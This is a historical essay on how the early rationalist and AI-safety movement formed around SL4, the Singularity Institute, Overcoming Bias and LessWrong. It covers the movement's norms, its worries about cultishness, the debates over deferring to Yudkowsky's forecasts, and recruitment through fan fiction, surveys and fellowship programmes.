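# How the early rationalist and AI-safety movement built its field, and how its norms and public statements shaped its credibility

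## The people, places and organisations before 2015

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people who gathered around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, to study and practise better reasoning. It grew out of mailing lists of the late 1990s, where enthusiasts for future technology argued about nanotechnology, life extension and machines more intelligent than people. In 2000 one of these enthusiasts, the self-taught American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979), co-founded a non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Many of the first people to work on AI safety, the field that grew from concern about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, came out of this circle. Most outsiders who encountered the cause in its first decade learned of it through these few people, so its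 credibility (how ready a given audience is to take a speaker's claims seriously before checking them) depended a good deal on how they argued and what they said in public.

They came to fear what is called existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (born 1973) brought the term into use with a 2002 paper. Much of the money for AI safety later came from effective altruism, a movement, named around 2011, that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Field-building is deliberate work to increase the people, money, institutions and standing of a young field. Yudkowsky was already planning something like this in 1999, when he was nineteen.

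### The mailing lists

The Extropians list was a meeting place for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In September 1998 its subscribers argued about the "singularity", which in Yudkowsky's usage means the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. A selection of fifteen posts from that exchange, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), opens with the question of whether humans could understand their successors. Yudkowsky took part, as did Vernor Vinge, the novelist who had popularised the idea of a singularity. So did Robin Hanson (born 1959), an economist who has taught at George Mason University since 1999 and who became Yudkowsky's most persistent friendly critic.

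In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced an offshoot of the Extropians list for people who wanted to bring the singularity about "as fast as possible". In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that members of the Extropians list kept making the same complaints: there was too little talk of what to do now, nobody had the resources to do it, and too many posts were poor. He approved each member of the new list himself, looking for time, brains, influence or money. He thought the movement had plenty of brains and little money, so he would relax the standard of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" with a passing interest. The charter sent discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable in principle back to the Extropians list.

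SL4, the list that mattered more in the long run, carried its first message on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how startling an idea about future technology is. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by an early subscriber, describes a place for "all kinds of wild ideas" where the big subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental ability. In this account, members argued over whether such a machine would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky, who said dangerous, eventually persuaded the subscriber. SL4 was moderated and fairly strict about what belonged on it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one.

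### The Singularity Institute: from building a superintelligence to making one safe

The Institute began as a project to build smarter-than-human AI, which its successor now warns against. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which Yudkowsky posted to the lists on 1 January 2000, proposed a non-profit to fund and coordinate the creation of a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human, redesigns itself to be more intelligent, and uses its improved abilities to do so again until it passes human level. He set 2010 as the target date but preferred 2005.

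He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, rather than AI, was most likely to wipe out humanity, through war with self-made microscopic weapons. He wanted a friendly superintelligence to be built before that could happen. He expected opposition from the public and from governments, and advised his readers to resist regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. The plan covered recruitment and publicity as well as software. It called for finding rich supporters in Silicon Valley and choosing carefully which audiences heard the idea first and in what form.

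Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Institute on 27 July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute stated on its tax filings that its purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Two months before the founding, Yudkowsky had released a technical outline of such a machine. He announced it in a message, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000), in which he wrote that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

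That September Natasha Vita-More, a prominent Extropian, asked whether the new Institute meant to do research on machine intelligence or to exercise a belief system. Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence," as quoted in a reply by the Institute's director, Atkins (2000), *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*. In April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the Institute's long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first machine to surpass human intelligence.

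Safety was part of the programme from the first year, as a property of the machine they intended to build. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the design features he thought would make an AI benevolent and how its psychology would differ from a human's. His estimate of how hard this would be changed between 2000 and 2003, when he went through what he later called a naturalistic awakening. He concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, which, if correct, meant that building one quickly would no longer be desirable.

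The clearest record of the halfway point is the Institute's first bulletin, from May 2004, by its new executive director, Tyler Emerson. Emerson (2004) wrote in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* that the aim was still to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence. The Institute was hiring programmers to build it and had confirmed two, one of them Yudkowsky. But Emerson also set out a policy that the Institute would not begin any project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. The theory that might supply the proof was unfinished, so construction now had to wait for the safety research. The combination of aims was somewhat awkward, and elsewhere in the bulletin readers were told that the way to accelerate the singularity was to accelerate AI.

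It was a tiny operation. The bulletin asked for $10,000 in matching funds towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. It also listed the gifts from March and April 2004: $7,000 from one donor, $1,200 from another, and a few smaller sums, some of $10 a month.

The Institute's own papers suggest that it turned to safety more gradually than later summaries imply when they date the change to 2005, as they sometimes do. Its 2007 mission statement, as given in Timelines Wiki's chronology, still included developing AGI, now described as "safe, stable, and self-modifying". The 2010 version shifted the emphasis to theory and added fostering a research community, which was effectively field-building. Yet in early 2011, according to interview notes hosted by Open Philanthropy (2011), staff told a visitor that Yudkowsky was going to an AGI conference at Google partly to make the contacts he would need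 for a team to build a friendly AI "down the line". The 2013 mission statement put the positive impact of smarter-than-human intelligence first, followed by research, public awareness and advice, and listed building a machine last, to be done only "as necessary".

Yudkowsky proposed 2010 as the target date for a superhuman AI and within five months declared that the theory of general intelligence had arrived, which a critic can call overconfident. But he and his colleagues also talked themselves out of their founding plan, publicly and without being forced to, which an admirer can cite in their favor. The documents support both views, and both have persisted.

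### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Yudkowsky had trouble finding people who could help him. According to LessWrong's own history page, he was often frustrated by correspondents on SL4 who could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (the probability rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence), then withdrew to do the research alone. When that went more slowly than he had hoped, he decided to teach reasoning first and recruit AI safety researchers from those who learned it. The memoirist of SL4 remembers exasperating Yudkowsky so much by failing at some basic Bayesian reasoning that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to the theorem.

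Yudkowsky did this teaching at first on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the ways human judgement goes wrong, which Hanson started in November 2006. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces an early list of twenty-one contributors, which begins with Bostrom and includes Yudkowsky and several academics. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study risks of this kind, and he gave the circle a foothold in a university, which Yudkowsky, who had no degree, could not. *everything-list and the Singularity*, a post inviting another mailing list to take an interest, mentions that Bostrom also sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board.

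In November and December 2008 the blog's two main writers, Yudkowsky and Hanson, debated at length there. Yudkowsky held that a single AI, once able to improve itself, could pull ahead of the rest of the world in a very short time, which they nicknamed "foom". Hanson thought that growth would spread across many competitors, as it had in earlier economic revolutions, and that computer emulations of human brains were the more likely route to machine intelligence. The Institute later published the exchange as a book under both names, with the two men trading chapters, which shows how willing Yudkowsky was to accept opposition on the question he cared about most.

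Yudkowsky's posts then became the starting material for his own site, LessWrong. A test version went up on 26 February 2009, and general posting opened on 5 March, as Overcoming Bias was becoming Hanson's personal blog. By April Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, science and AI that served as a sort of curriculum for the new site. Some early users came from SL4. Readers could vote posts and comments up or down, and at its height the site drew more than 15,000 page views a day. In 2010 Yudkowsky also began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that reached a different audience.

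### Life in the Bay Area

In February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and within a year it had the rich Silicon Valley supporter that the 2000 plan had called for. The investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000 and joined the advisory board in February 2006. That May the Institute held the first Singularity Summit, a day of talks at Stanford University on where AI and other technologies were heading. It held more summits until 2012.

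Michael Vassar became the Institute's president in February 2009. Much of his work was outward-facing, and people curious about the Institute tended to end up talking to him. That year the Institute also ran a programme for visiting fellows, who stayed for several weeks to work on friendly AI and rationality. Many of them had first come across the Institute through LessWrong. After an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, noticed discrepancies in the accounts, the Institute found that a former contractor had embezzled $118,803 in 2009.

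Some followers of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had co-founded in 2007, wanted to know whether the Institute was worth a donation. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), GiveWell said it was interested in the community because so many members thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible. It acknowledged that its knowledge so far came from the two blogs and a conversation with Vassar.

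Karnofsky interviewed the staff in February 2011. The interview notes are at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that later grew out of GiveWell and that Karnofsky went on to run. They describe the books on rationality that Yudkowsky was writing and a plan for a panel of eminent experts who would sort out the literature on subjects like diet. The panel was meant partly to show that there is such a thing as "skill at making sense of the world". Karnofsky doubted that this had much to do with AI. His fuller verdict, in May 2012, became one of the turning points in the Institute's history.

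Luke Muehlhauser arrived at the Singularity Institute as an intern in April 2011, was struck by how disorganised it was, and became executive director that November. He stayed until 2015. Vassar left in early 2012 to start MetaMed, a personalised medical research company. The Institute's 2011 strategic plan formalised what had been happening for two years. Alongside research on friendly AI theory and estimates of AI risk, it listed cultivating LessWrong and "the greater rationality community" as a resource, and recruiting supporters there. The blog's readers had come to learn to think better, and the Institute also saw them as a source of talent and money. None of this was secret, but it helps explain why outsiders later found it hard to distinguish the community from the cause.

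After a "minicamp" on rationality in the summer of 2011, its organisers filed the papers for a separate non-profit to teach in person, and in May 2012 they announced its name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, was among its founders. CFAR ran workshops that tried to turn ideas about reasoning into habits, and it made some effort to find out whether they worked. The SL4 memoirist volunteered for a study, was assigned to the control group, and claims to have avoided the workshops ever since to preserve the experiment. Around this time the memoirist moved to Berkeley, into a shared house with Michael Anissimov, who had handled the Institute's publicity. People like these increasingly worked, lived and socialised with the same people.

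### The writers scatter

LessWrong's activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, and then its best-known authors gradually left. The site's own history gives mostly positive reasons. The Bay Area scene had grown and took up people's time, CFAR was developing its methods offline, MIRI had enough support for Yudkowsky to return to research, and other writers wanted their own voice without having to consider whether a subject suited the site. According to an account on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, Yudkowsky turned to fan fiction instead. That account also puts more weight on the loss of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of LessWrong's most popular contributors, who opened his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013. By 2015 activity on LessWrong was a fraction of what it had been, and it didn't really recover until the site was rebuilt in late 2017.

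People at the time called this the diaspora. The SL4 memoirist thinks it did the community good, because members had to stop relying on Yudkowsky and lead themselves. It also meant that a newcomer in 2014 could discover the ideas through a blog, a workshop, a local meetup or an effective altruism group without reading the Sequences. The Institute narrowed its work in the same period. It sold the Summit to Singularity University, an unrelated education company, in December 2012, took its new name the next month, and cut back public outreach in favour of mathematical research. Others soon took over making the wider case for worrying about AI, with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

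### What the evidence can bear

The written record of this small movement is enormous. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes 256,000 messages from twenty years searchable, and most of LessWrong is still online. But archives contain only what people wrote down and left public, and Yudkowsky's 1999 list treated every post as semi-confidential unless its author marked it otherwise. Memoirs fill some of the gaps but have gaps of their own. The SL4 veteran calls his own timeline fuzzy, and he is writing as someone who stayed and is glad he did. Volunteer chronologies also need checking. The summary on Timelines Wiki credits Yudkowsky with founding Overcoming Bias, while the site's dated entry credits Hanson. The site also dates the launch of the 1999 list to 11 March, an error found in the list's charter, although the announcement of 5 April clearly refers to 11 April as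 a future date. The community's surveys of itself have good numbers on members, but they miss readers who disliked LessWrong in 2010 and left, and those readers matter most in working out who was put off. Comparisons with other movements can include people like them, but rest on a few cases that differ from this one in many ways.

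## The norms set out in the founding texts

The rationalists never adopted a written code. Their norms for how members argue, judge claims and treat one another come mostly from essays that Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias and LessWrong between 2007 and 2009. He wrote fast, often an essay a day, and some of the essays are in tension with each other. Most of the norms gave members reasons to trust one another, but several also made it harder for outsiders to trust the group. The clearest example is the disregard for credentials.

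### Arguments above credentials

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, describes a man called Arthur who hears two surprising claims about rocks, both made without reasons. Arthur judges the claim from a famous geologist 90% likely to be true and the one from a teenage delinquent 10% likely, because he has only the speakers to go on. Then two people make surprising claims about physics. One gives a detailed argument with references and the other gives a poor one with several leaps of faith, so Arthur can now judge the arguments themselves.

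The title borrows a term from probability theory. One fact "screens off" another if, once you know the first, learning the second should not change your estimate. Suppose experts tend to believe a claim because there are good arguments for it. Then their belief is evidence for the claim only by way of those arguments:

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Yudkowsky argued that once someone has fully weighed an argument, hearing that a famous physicist accepts it shouldn't sway them any further. This only works if they can see the whole argument and are able to assess it. He conceded that in practice nobody can stop relying on authority entirely, because an expert is more likely to know of evidence that the argument left out.

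Within the group, the norm put members on a more equal footing. A student could correct the founder, and the founder, who had no degree, could challenge a professor. But a journalist or donor with half an hour to spare can't work through a long argument about machine superintelligence, and has little to go on besides credentials. The rationalists were asking to be judged on their arguments, which most of their audience had no way to evaluate.

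Some of what specialists saw in rationalist writing put them off. In *Rat Traps*, Han, who read the rationalist blogs for years without joining the community, thinks that Yudkowsky got further by teaching himself than almost anyone does. But Han also thinks that Yudkowsky's habit of reasoning everything out from scratch makes him condescending and sometimes leads him to rework what others have already worked out. Han's example is a recent post on universal basic income, in which Yudkowsky explains why poverty persists by inventing a country called Anoxistan, but barely discusses the research on the subject. Han also complains that rationalist bloggers mostly cite one another.

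People who distrust experts don't necessarily think for themselves. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," the AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, spoke to ten people connected with its small offshoot groups, some of which turned coercive. In Brennan's account, people decide that society is wrong, find that they can't do better alone, and look for someone who can. That seems plausible to me, and for any other movement too, though interviews that start from groups that went wrong can't establish how often it happens.

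### Admitting error and stating odds

In a 2007 essay on the importance of saying "oops", Yudkowsky advised readers to admit a mistake all at once, since people who concede it gradually can spend years defending what is left. He made some effort to follow this advice, publishing a series in 2008 about his own earlier errors, including those behind the Institute's founding plan. Han found these pieces painfully personal and a little self-mythologising.

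Members tended to respect a public retraction, because the writer gives something up by making one, and this suggests that the next claim is sincere too. An outsider could instead notice that Yudkowsky had sounded just as sure before he changed his mind.

The norm of stating probabilities was supposed to help with this. If a writer gives many predictions an 80% chance, readers can check whether about eight in ten come true, which they can't do for predictions called "quite likely". Rationalists call this match between stated probabilities and results calibration, and Brennan mentions that residents of Benton House, the community's first group house, played calibration games for fun. Betting adds a financial penalty for overstating one's confidence. Someone who believes a claim at 80% should be willing to risk up to $4 to win $1, because at $4 the expected gain (0.8 × $1) equals the expected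 loss (0.2 × $4). Hanson had argued since the 1990s that betting markets could judge scientific disputes better than reputations do, and he brought that enthusiasm to Overcoming Bias.

Forecasts of human extinction are hard to test by scoring or betting, because there is no series of past cases to score and anyone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan found a way round the second problem in 2017. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out humanity by the start of 2030. This amounts to a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. The bet is decent evidence that Yudkowsky meant what he said, but it doesn't show whether he was correct.

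Numerical probabilities can also irritate people who aren't used to them. A rationalist who says "90%" is admitting they might be wrong, but others may hear false precision. The "epistemic status" label, a note at the top of a post stating how confident the author is, can irritate readers too. Han thought it was clever when Scott Alexander used it on Slate Star Codex, but found it tiresome once Alexander's fans had copied it everywhere.

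### Politics and AI as unwelcome subjects

In *Politics Is the Mind-Killer* (February 2007), his best-known essay on politics, Yudkowsky argued that people treat political arguments as soldiers: once they know which side they are on, they defend every argument for it and attack every argument against it. He asked writers to illustrate points about reasoning with examples from outside current party politics. He said he was not asking for an apolitical blog, but on LessWrong his advice became a general reluctance to discuss politics.

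The norm of avoiding political argument let libertarians and social democrats work on the same questions without fighting, but it also left outsiders to guess at the group's politics. According to Han, admitting to reading rationalist blogs can feel like a social misstep in progressive circles, partly because the community has a reputation for being libertarian. In the 2024 survey of Scott Alexander's readers, only about 20% chose "libertarian", against 35% for "liberal" and 30% for "social democratic". Han puts more of the blame on the few members who give a respectful hearing to writers like Nick Land, the philosopher most associated with accelerationism. The norm also makes it hard for the community to disown anyone.

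For its first couple of months, LessWrong also discouraged discussion of AI. Its notice for new users asked them not to discuss artificial general intelligence or the singularity until the end of April 2009, so that the site could become a place for discussing rationality before its founder's other interest took over. Yudkowsky worked around the rule in his own posts. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (March 2009), he describes running a fundraising appeal for a non-profit "that may not be named", and he replaces its name with asterisks when quoting a donor. The book edition identifies the non-profit as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

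The ban gave the essays on reasoning a chance to win readers who would have left at the first mention of superintelligence. Those readers might later feel lured in, especially once the Institute listed the community among its resources. But an accusation of concealment would be fairly weak, because the restriction was public and short, and Yudkowsky had debated AI with Hanson only a few months earlier.

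### Votes and moderators

LessWrong's readers did much of the moderating by voting. The site hid comments whose score fell too low, and a member's "karma" was the total of votes on everything he or she had written. Many early users were reluctant to downvote, and Yudkowsky wrote *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* in April 2009 to persuade them to do so.

He thought that good online communities usually die because nobody is willing to throw anyone out. A fool arrives, and the regulars feel obliged to correct him, so he comes to dominate the conversation. Then the members with the highest standards leave, since they have the best alternatives, and the average quality falls further. He wrote that academics who regard all censorship as a sin forget that universities keep fools out with high fees and keep students in line with grades. He expected his readers to worry that they were voting a comment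 down only because they disagreed with it, but he guessed that nine times out of ten the comment really was bad.

He gave no evidence for the nine in ten, and a group would find that figure comforting whether or not it was true. The voting system could not show whether it was true either, because the same button expressed both "this is badly argued" and "I think this is wrong". LessWrong only separated the two in 2022, when it added a vote for agreement.

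To members, a high score meant that demanding readers had checked a piece of work. But a newcomer who raised an objection that the regulars had answered many times might see it voted out of view within hours, and conclude that members didn't want the criticism they claimed to love.

The essay goes further on moderators than on votes. Yudkowsky says that he usually supports moderators even when he is on the other side of a dispute, and that a community with truly abusive moderators is probably not worth saving. He was the most powerful person on the site when he wrote this. The next year he deleted a post about a hypothetical future AI, later nicknamed the "basilisk", and the deletion drew far more attention to the post than it would likely have received otherwise.

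### Learning to agree

*Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* describes a fundraising appeal sent to several mailing lists. People immediately began posting their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the mission, and others suggested different sources of money without offering to approach them. Donations were also coming in, some with enthusiastic private notes, but no donor said anything in public. A donor who read the lists the next day would have seen many objections and no sign that anyone else had given.

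Yudkowsky contrasted this with the synagogue of his childhood, where members called out their pledges from their seats and raised any objections at another time. He blamed two habits of what he called the atheist, libertarian, technophile, science-fiction-fan, programmer crowd. The first was a culture of objections, in which people show their cleverness by finding flaws. He thought his readers would be horrified by a conference where everyone in the queue for the microphone praised the speaker and sat down, but would think it normal if everyone in the queue had only complaints. The second was embarrassment about strong feeling, as if a rational person had to be like Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*.

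He wanted people to voice their support as well as their disagreements, because a group that hears only objections also has a distorted picture of what its members think. He wrote that if he were training rationalists, he would give lessons in both dissent and conformity, perhaps with everyone in uniform for a day.

The culture of objections had been one of the group's better selling points. A visitor who saw the Institute's own supporters criticizing its appeal could at least tell that they weren't obedient followers. Open agreement made it easier for a tiny non-profit to raise the money and start the projects it badly needed, but applause for a leader and talk of causes worth dying for are also what people expect from a cult. Yudkowsky knew this, and says in the essay that the uniforms would look like an admission of being one.

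### The fear of becoming a cult

Yudkowsky had been worrying in print about groups becoming cultish since December 2007. *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* starts with a press report that Wikipedia's senior administrators had become obsessed with banning critics. Yudkowsky hadn't checked the report, but he argued that, if true, it needed no special explanation. He thought any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, will slide towards favouring insiders and revering leaders, just as a house warms up in summer when the air conditioning is off. Because cultishness comes in degrees, he thought a group should ask how cultish it is and in what ways, rather than whether it is a cult. Scientists can similarly ask how much a famous name helps a paper get into a journal and whether anonymous review reduces the effect.

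Yudkowsky's main example was a group that, like his own, prized reason. The novelist Ayn Rand had gathered a circle in New York around reason and individualism, and she eventually expelled people who contradicted her. The sceptic Michael Shermer had blamed Rand's belief that certainty was possible. In *Guardians of Ayn Rand*, Yudkowsky objects that chemists are certain about atoms and haven't become a cult. He describes a more ordinary process in which admirers praised Rand, she enjoyed it too much to stop them, and she found that she could crush people and did. After she fell out with her lover and deputy, Nathaniel Branden, over another woman, the moderates left and only the most devoted stayed. The circle therefore became more extreme without anyone changing their mind, an effect Yudkowsky called "evaporative cooling".

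Yudkowsky's remedy was the advice he thought Rand should have given: "Study science, not just me!" He argued that no one person could sustain a whole science, and that Rand's followers had treated her philosophy as complete once she died. He told his own readers to learn probability theory and cognitive science, read history, and expect later generations to surpass everyone they admired, presumably including him.

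At least one member thought this unfair to Rand. *In Defense of Ayn Rand*, a post on LessWrong, accuses the essay of disregarding evidence and asks for a more charitable portrait. The member also asked whether the post counted as "mind killing", the site's term for political talk that stops people thinking. Someone replied that the post had failed to address the main charge, that Rand's philosophy was a closed system. This is a small example of what the norms called for, in that members could attack a founding essay on the founder's own site and the reply dealt with the argument.

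The third essay, *Cultish Countercultishness*, says the most about outsiders. People often asked Yudkowsky whether his group was a cult, which annoyed him. He noticed that they asked far more often when he talked about powerful AI than about probability theory, although he thought either cause could become cultish. He suspected that they were mostly afraid of looking odd to their friends, since few of them would ask the same about a political rally. He advised them to watch how a group reasons and to look at its characteristics one at a time. He considered sleep deprivation and threats against dissenters reason enough to stay away, whether or not the group was called a cult.

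I would call most of that good advice from a neutral party, but it has an obvious weakness coming from the leader of the group in question. Yudkowsky notes in the essay that lists of cult characteristics typically include members learning to distrust outside criticism as having hidden motives. He then tells readers that people who raise the question of cults mostly have a hidden motive, the fear of standing out. He saw that he couldn't win, and warned readers not to repeat his argument in a hurry to a nervous friend, who would hear it as a confession. By March 2009, in *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?*, he was less anxious, and said that he had worried more before he began reading Hacker News, a forum for programmers. But he admitted that he couldn't look inside his readers' heads to find out why they agreed with him.

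Some of the remedies worked better than others. Brennan credits Yudkowsky with keeping his distance from community-building, discouraging isolation and surrounding himself with people who disagree with him. Yet several of Brennan's interviewees felt that the Sequences contain the raw material for a cult, because they seem to promise that a better way of thinking will make the reader one of the few who shape humanity's future. Han thinks "fandom" is a better word than "cult", and describes bloggers who crave Scott Alexander's approval and pore over the Sequences like scripture. If Han is right, readers did not fully follow the advice to study science and not just the founder.

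### Yudkowsky's forecasts as a test

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much weight people should give to Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger from AI. A few years earlier, Garfinkel had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn the field's history, and had come away thinking that Yudkowsky's track record was worse than people assumed. He was prompted to publish by the "Death with Dignity" post that April, in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's early death as all but certain.

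The clearest example in the review is from 1999, when Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to kill everyone. Garfinkel also cited Yudkowsky's early hopes of building a superhuman AI by around 2010, and his confidence in the "foom" debate. Yudkowsky's reliance on "coherence arguments" was a more debatable example. These arguments hold that an agent whose choices never work against each other must behave as if it were maximising a single quantity. Garfinkel concluded that readers should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who seemed smart and had spent a reasonable time on AI risk.

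Garfinkel acknowledged that his examples were cherry-picked and that he had used the ones that came to mind first. He had originally meant to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career, but he dropped this because he couldn't show that the cases were representative. His list shows that Yudkowsky made some wrong predictions, but it can't show how often he was wrong, because nobody has counted the correct ones. A full list of dated forecasts with probabilities would be far better evidence. The norm about stating odds was meant to produce such lists, but Garfinkel had to work from old prose.

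Some readers objected that a nineteen-year-old's views on nanotechnology deserve about as much attention as a silly school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few teenagers decide a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it, and that the forecast closely resembles the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022. This persuades me that the early forecast is relevant, though one early error is still weak evidence about a man in his forties. After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he had under-supported his main conclusion, because he had never weighed the misses against Yudkowsky's originality, and that he might leave out the coherence arguments altogether.

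Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, voted the post down even though he agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. Anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, he argued, and the researchers with clean records mostly have them because they never made a big claim. On his view people should look to a thinker like Yudkowsky for which ideas to take seriously, and the exact probabilities matter much less. He offered a calculation. Suppose Yudkowsky gives his key claims a 90% chance of being right and everyone else gives them 10%. Halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, and give the result 30% of the weight:

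0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

That is only about twice the 10% you would get by ignoring him, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes whether a grant is worth making.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the differences were often thousands of times larger. For example, a grant to prevent an engineered pandemic from causing extinction matters in only one world out of 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but in more than half of them if the chance is below 50%. Someone who adopts the 99.99% figure attributed to Yudkowsky should therefore value the grant at a tiny fraction of what Shah would. Shah acknowledged that he knew the figure only second-hand, and he adjusted his view when another participant doubted it. Ngo answered that people should ask what each general view of the problem would recommend and divide their effort among the recommendations, rather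 than borrow individual numbers. Shah replied that the weight given to each view would then matter a great deal, since cutting one view's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would redirect a fifth of all effort.

I think Shah's argument is stronger for donors and people choosing careers, who have to decide between causes now, and Ngo's is stronger for researchers looking for ideas. Neither doubted that people were deferring to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel's evidence for this was that "Death with Dignity" upset many readers although it contained almost no new arguments. Some of them may have reasoned that Yudkowsky's loss of hope was itself evidence. That would be a sensible way to treat an authority, but *Argument Screens Off Authority* had told them to set aside that kind of evidence once they knew the arguments.

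## How people were recruited and how many came

Many more people wanted to think clearly than wanted to discuss superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's plan to teach reasoning first gave him a much larger audience to recruit from. The plan also assumed that the argument about superhuman AI was sound, because people trained to spot bad arguments would be harder to recruit with one. A sceptic would reply that anyone who spends months reading one writer's essays is likely to absorb his conclusions along with his methods. The fact that someone was recruited doesn't show whether they had evaluated the argument well or just absorbed its conclusion.

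### The essays and the novel

The Sequences were the first route into the movement, and reading them took a lot of effort. According to *2012 Survey Results*, about a quarter of respondents to that year's survey of LessWrong users had read nearly all of the essays, and 8.4% had not known that they existed. Almost half had never posted anything on the site.

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* was much easier to start. In Yudkowsky's story, an Oxford professor raises Harry, who arrives at his school determined to investigate magic by experiment. The chapters teach many of the same ideas as the Sequences. In an early chapter, Harry gives Hermione Granger a psychologist's number puzzle, which people usually fail because they only test cases that would confirm their guess. Yudkowsky published the story under the pen name "Less Wrong", so every reader saw the name of the site. It appeared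 in instalments from 2010, and Timelines Wiki dates the last one to 14 March 2015.

The novel was an effective advertisement. In the 2013 survey, 400 of 1,636 respondents (24.4%) said it had brought them to LessWrong, and more than half of all respondents had read the whole book. The share it had brought in was 28.5% in 2023 and 21.9% in 2024, ahead of every other source in both years. Many of those people had arrived while Yudkowsky was still writing, but the novel continued to draw newcomers. Of the 42 respondents in 2024 who had found the community within the past year, eight came through the novel and nine through Scott Alexander's blog. Almost nobody came through the press, and in 2023 only five people credited a favourable news story.

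The novel's readers were not quite the people the plan needed, at least not yet. An analysis of the 2012 responses found that they were younger than other members, more likely to be students, and less active on the site, but reported similar IQs.

### Meetups, fellowships and workshops

Some readers got to know each other at local meetups. In the 2013 survey, about 17% of respondents had some contact with other members in person. Ten years later, 40% had been to a meetup, though only 14% went regularly. More than four in five had never visited the community in California's Bay Area, where members shared houses and workplaces.

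The Singularity Institute's visiting fellowships were much narrower. Visitors stayed for several weeks, so the Institute could see how they worked before it considered hiring them, and they could find out whether they could tolerate the work.

CFAR's workshops came between the two. In 2013, 6.4% of survey respondents had attended a full workshop. The workshops' effect on attendees is unclear. In the 2024 survey, attendees felt more comfortable than non-attendees using some of the techniques, but only about a dozen respondents had attended. Its organiser also acknowledged that people who sign up for such a workshop may already have been more comfortable with the techniques.

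### Today's training programmes

The later programmes recruit directly for AI safety. The best known is MATS (originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which began in 2021 and pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. One reader of a 2022 headcount recalled that MATS had about 31 fellows and six mentors that summer. By spring 2026 there were so many similar programmes that a reviewer of the field's hiring needs expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical fellowships that year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

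According to MATS, 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10% founded an organisation in the field. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, grew out of the programme. These results are good, but they are self-reported, and MATS rejects most applicants and selects people who already want this career. Some of them would have found a job in the field anyway. To measure what the training added, MATS would need to compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

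The new programmes also let people enter the field without thinking of themselves as rationalists. A computer science student can now join a university AI safety group, apply for a fellowship and take a job at a laboratory without reading the Sequences.

### Who answered the surveys

Volunteers surveyed LessWrong's users eleven times between 2009 and 2024. The first survey had 166 respondents and the second, in 2011, had 1,090. The number of respondents reached 3,083 in 2016, fell to 61 in 2020, rose to 558 in 2023, and fell again to 279 in 2024.

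These totals are a bad guide to the size of the community. The survey got its most responses in 2016, when activity on LessWrong was far below its peak. The organiser of the 2024 survey blamed the fall in responses partly on a busy December, when he did less to publicise it. Alexander's blog, by then called Astral Codex Ten, got 5,982 responses to its own survey that year, helped by an email to every subscriber.

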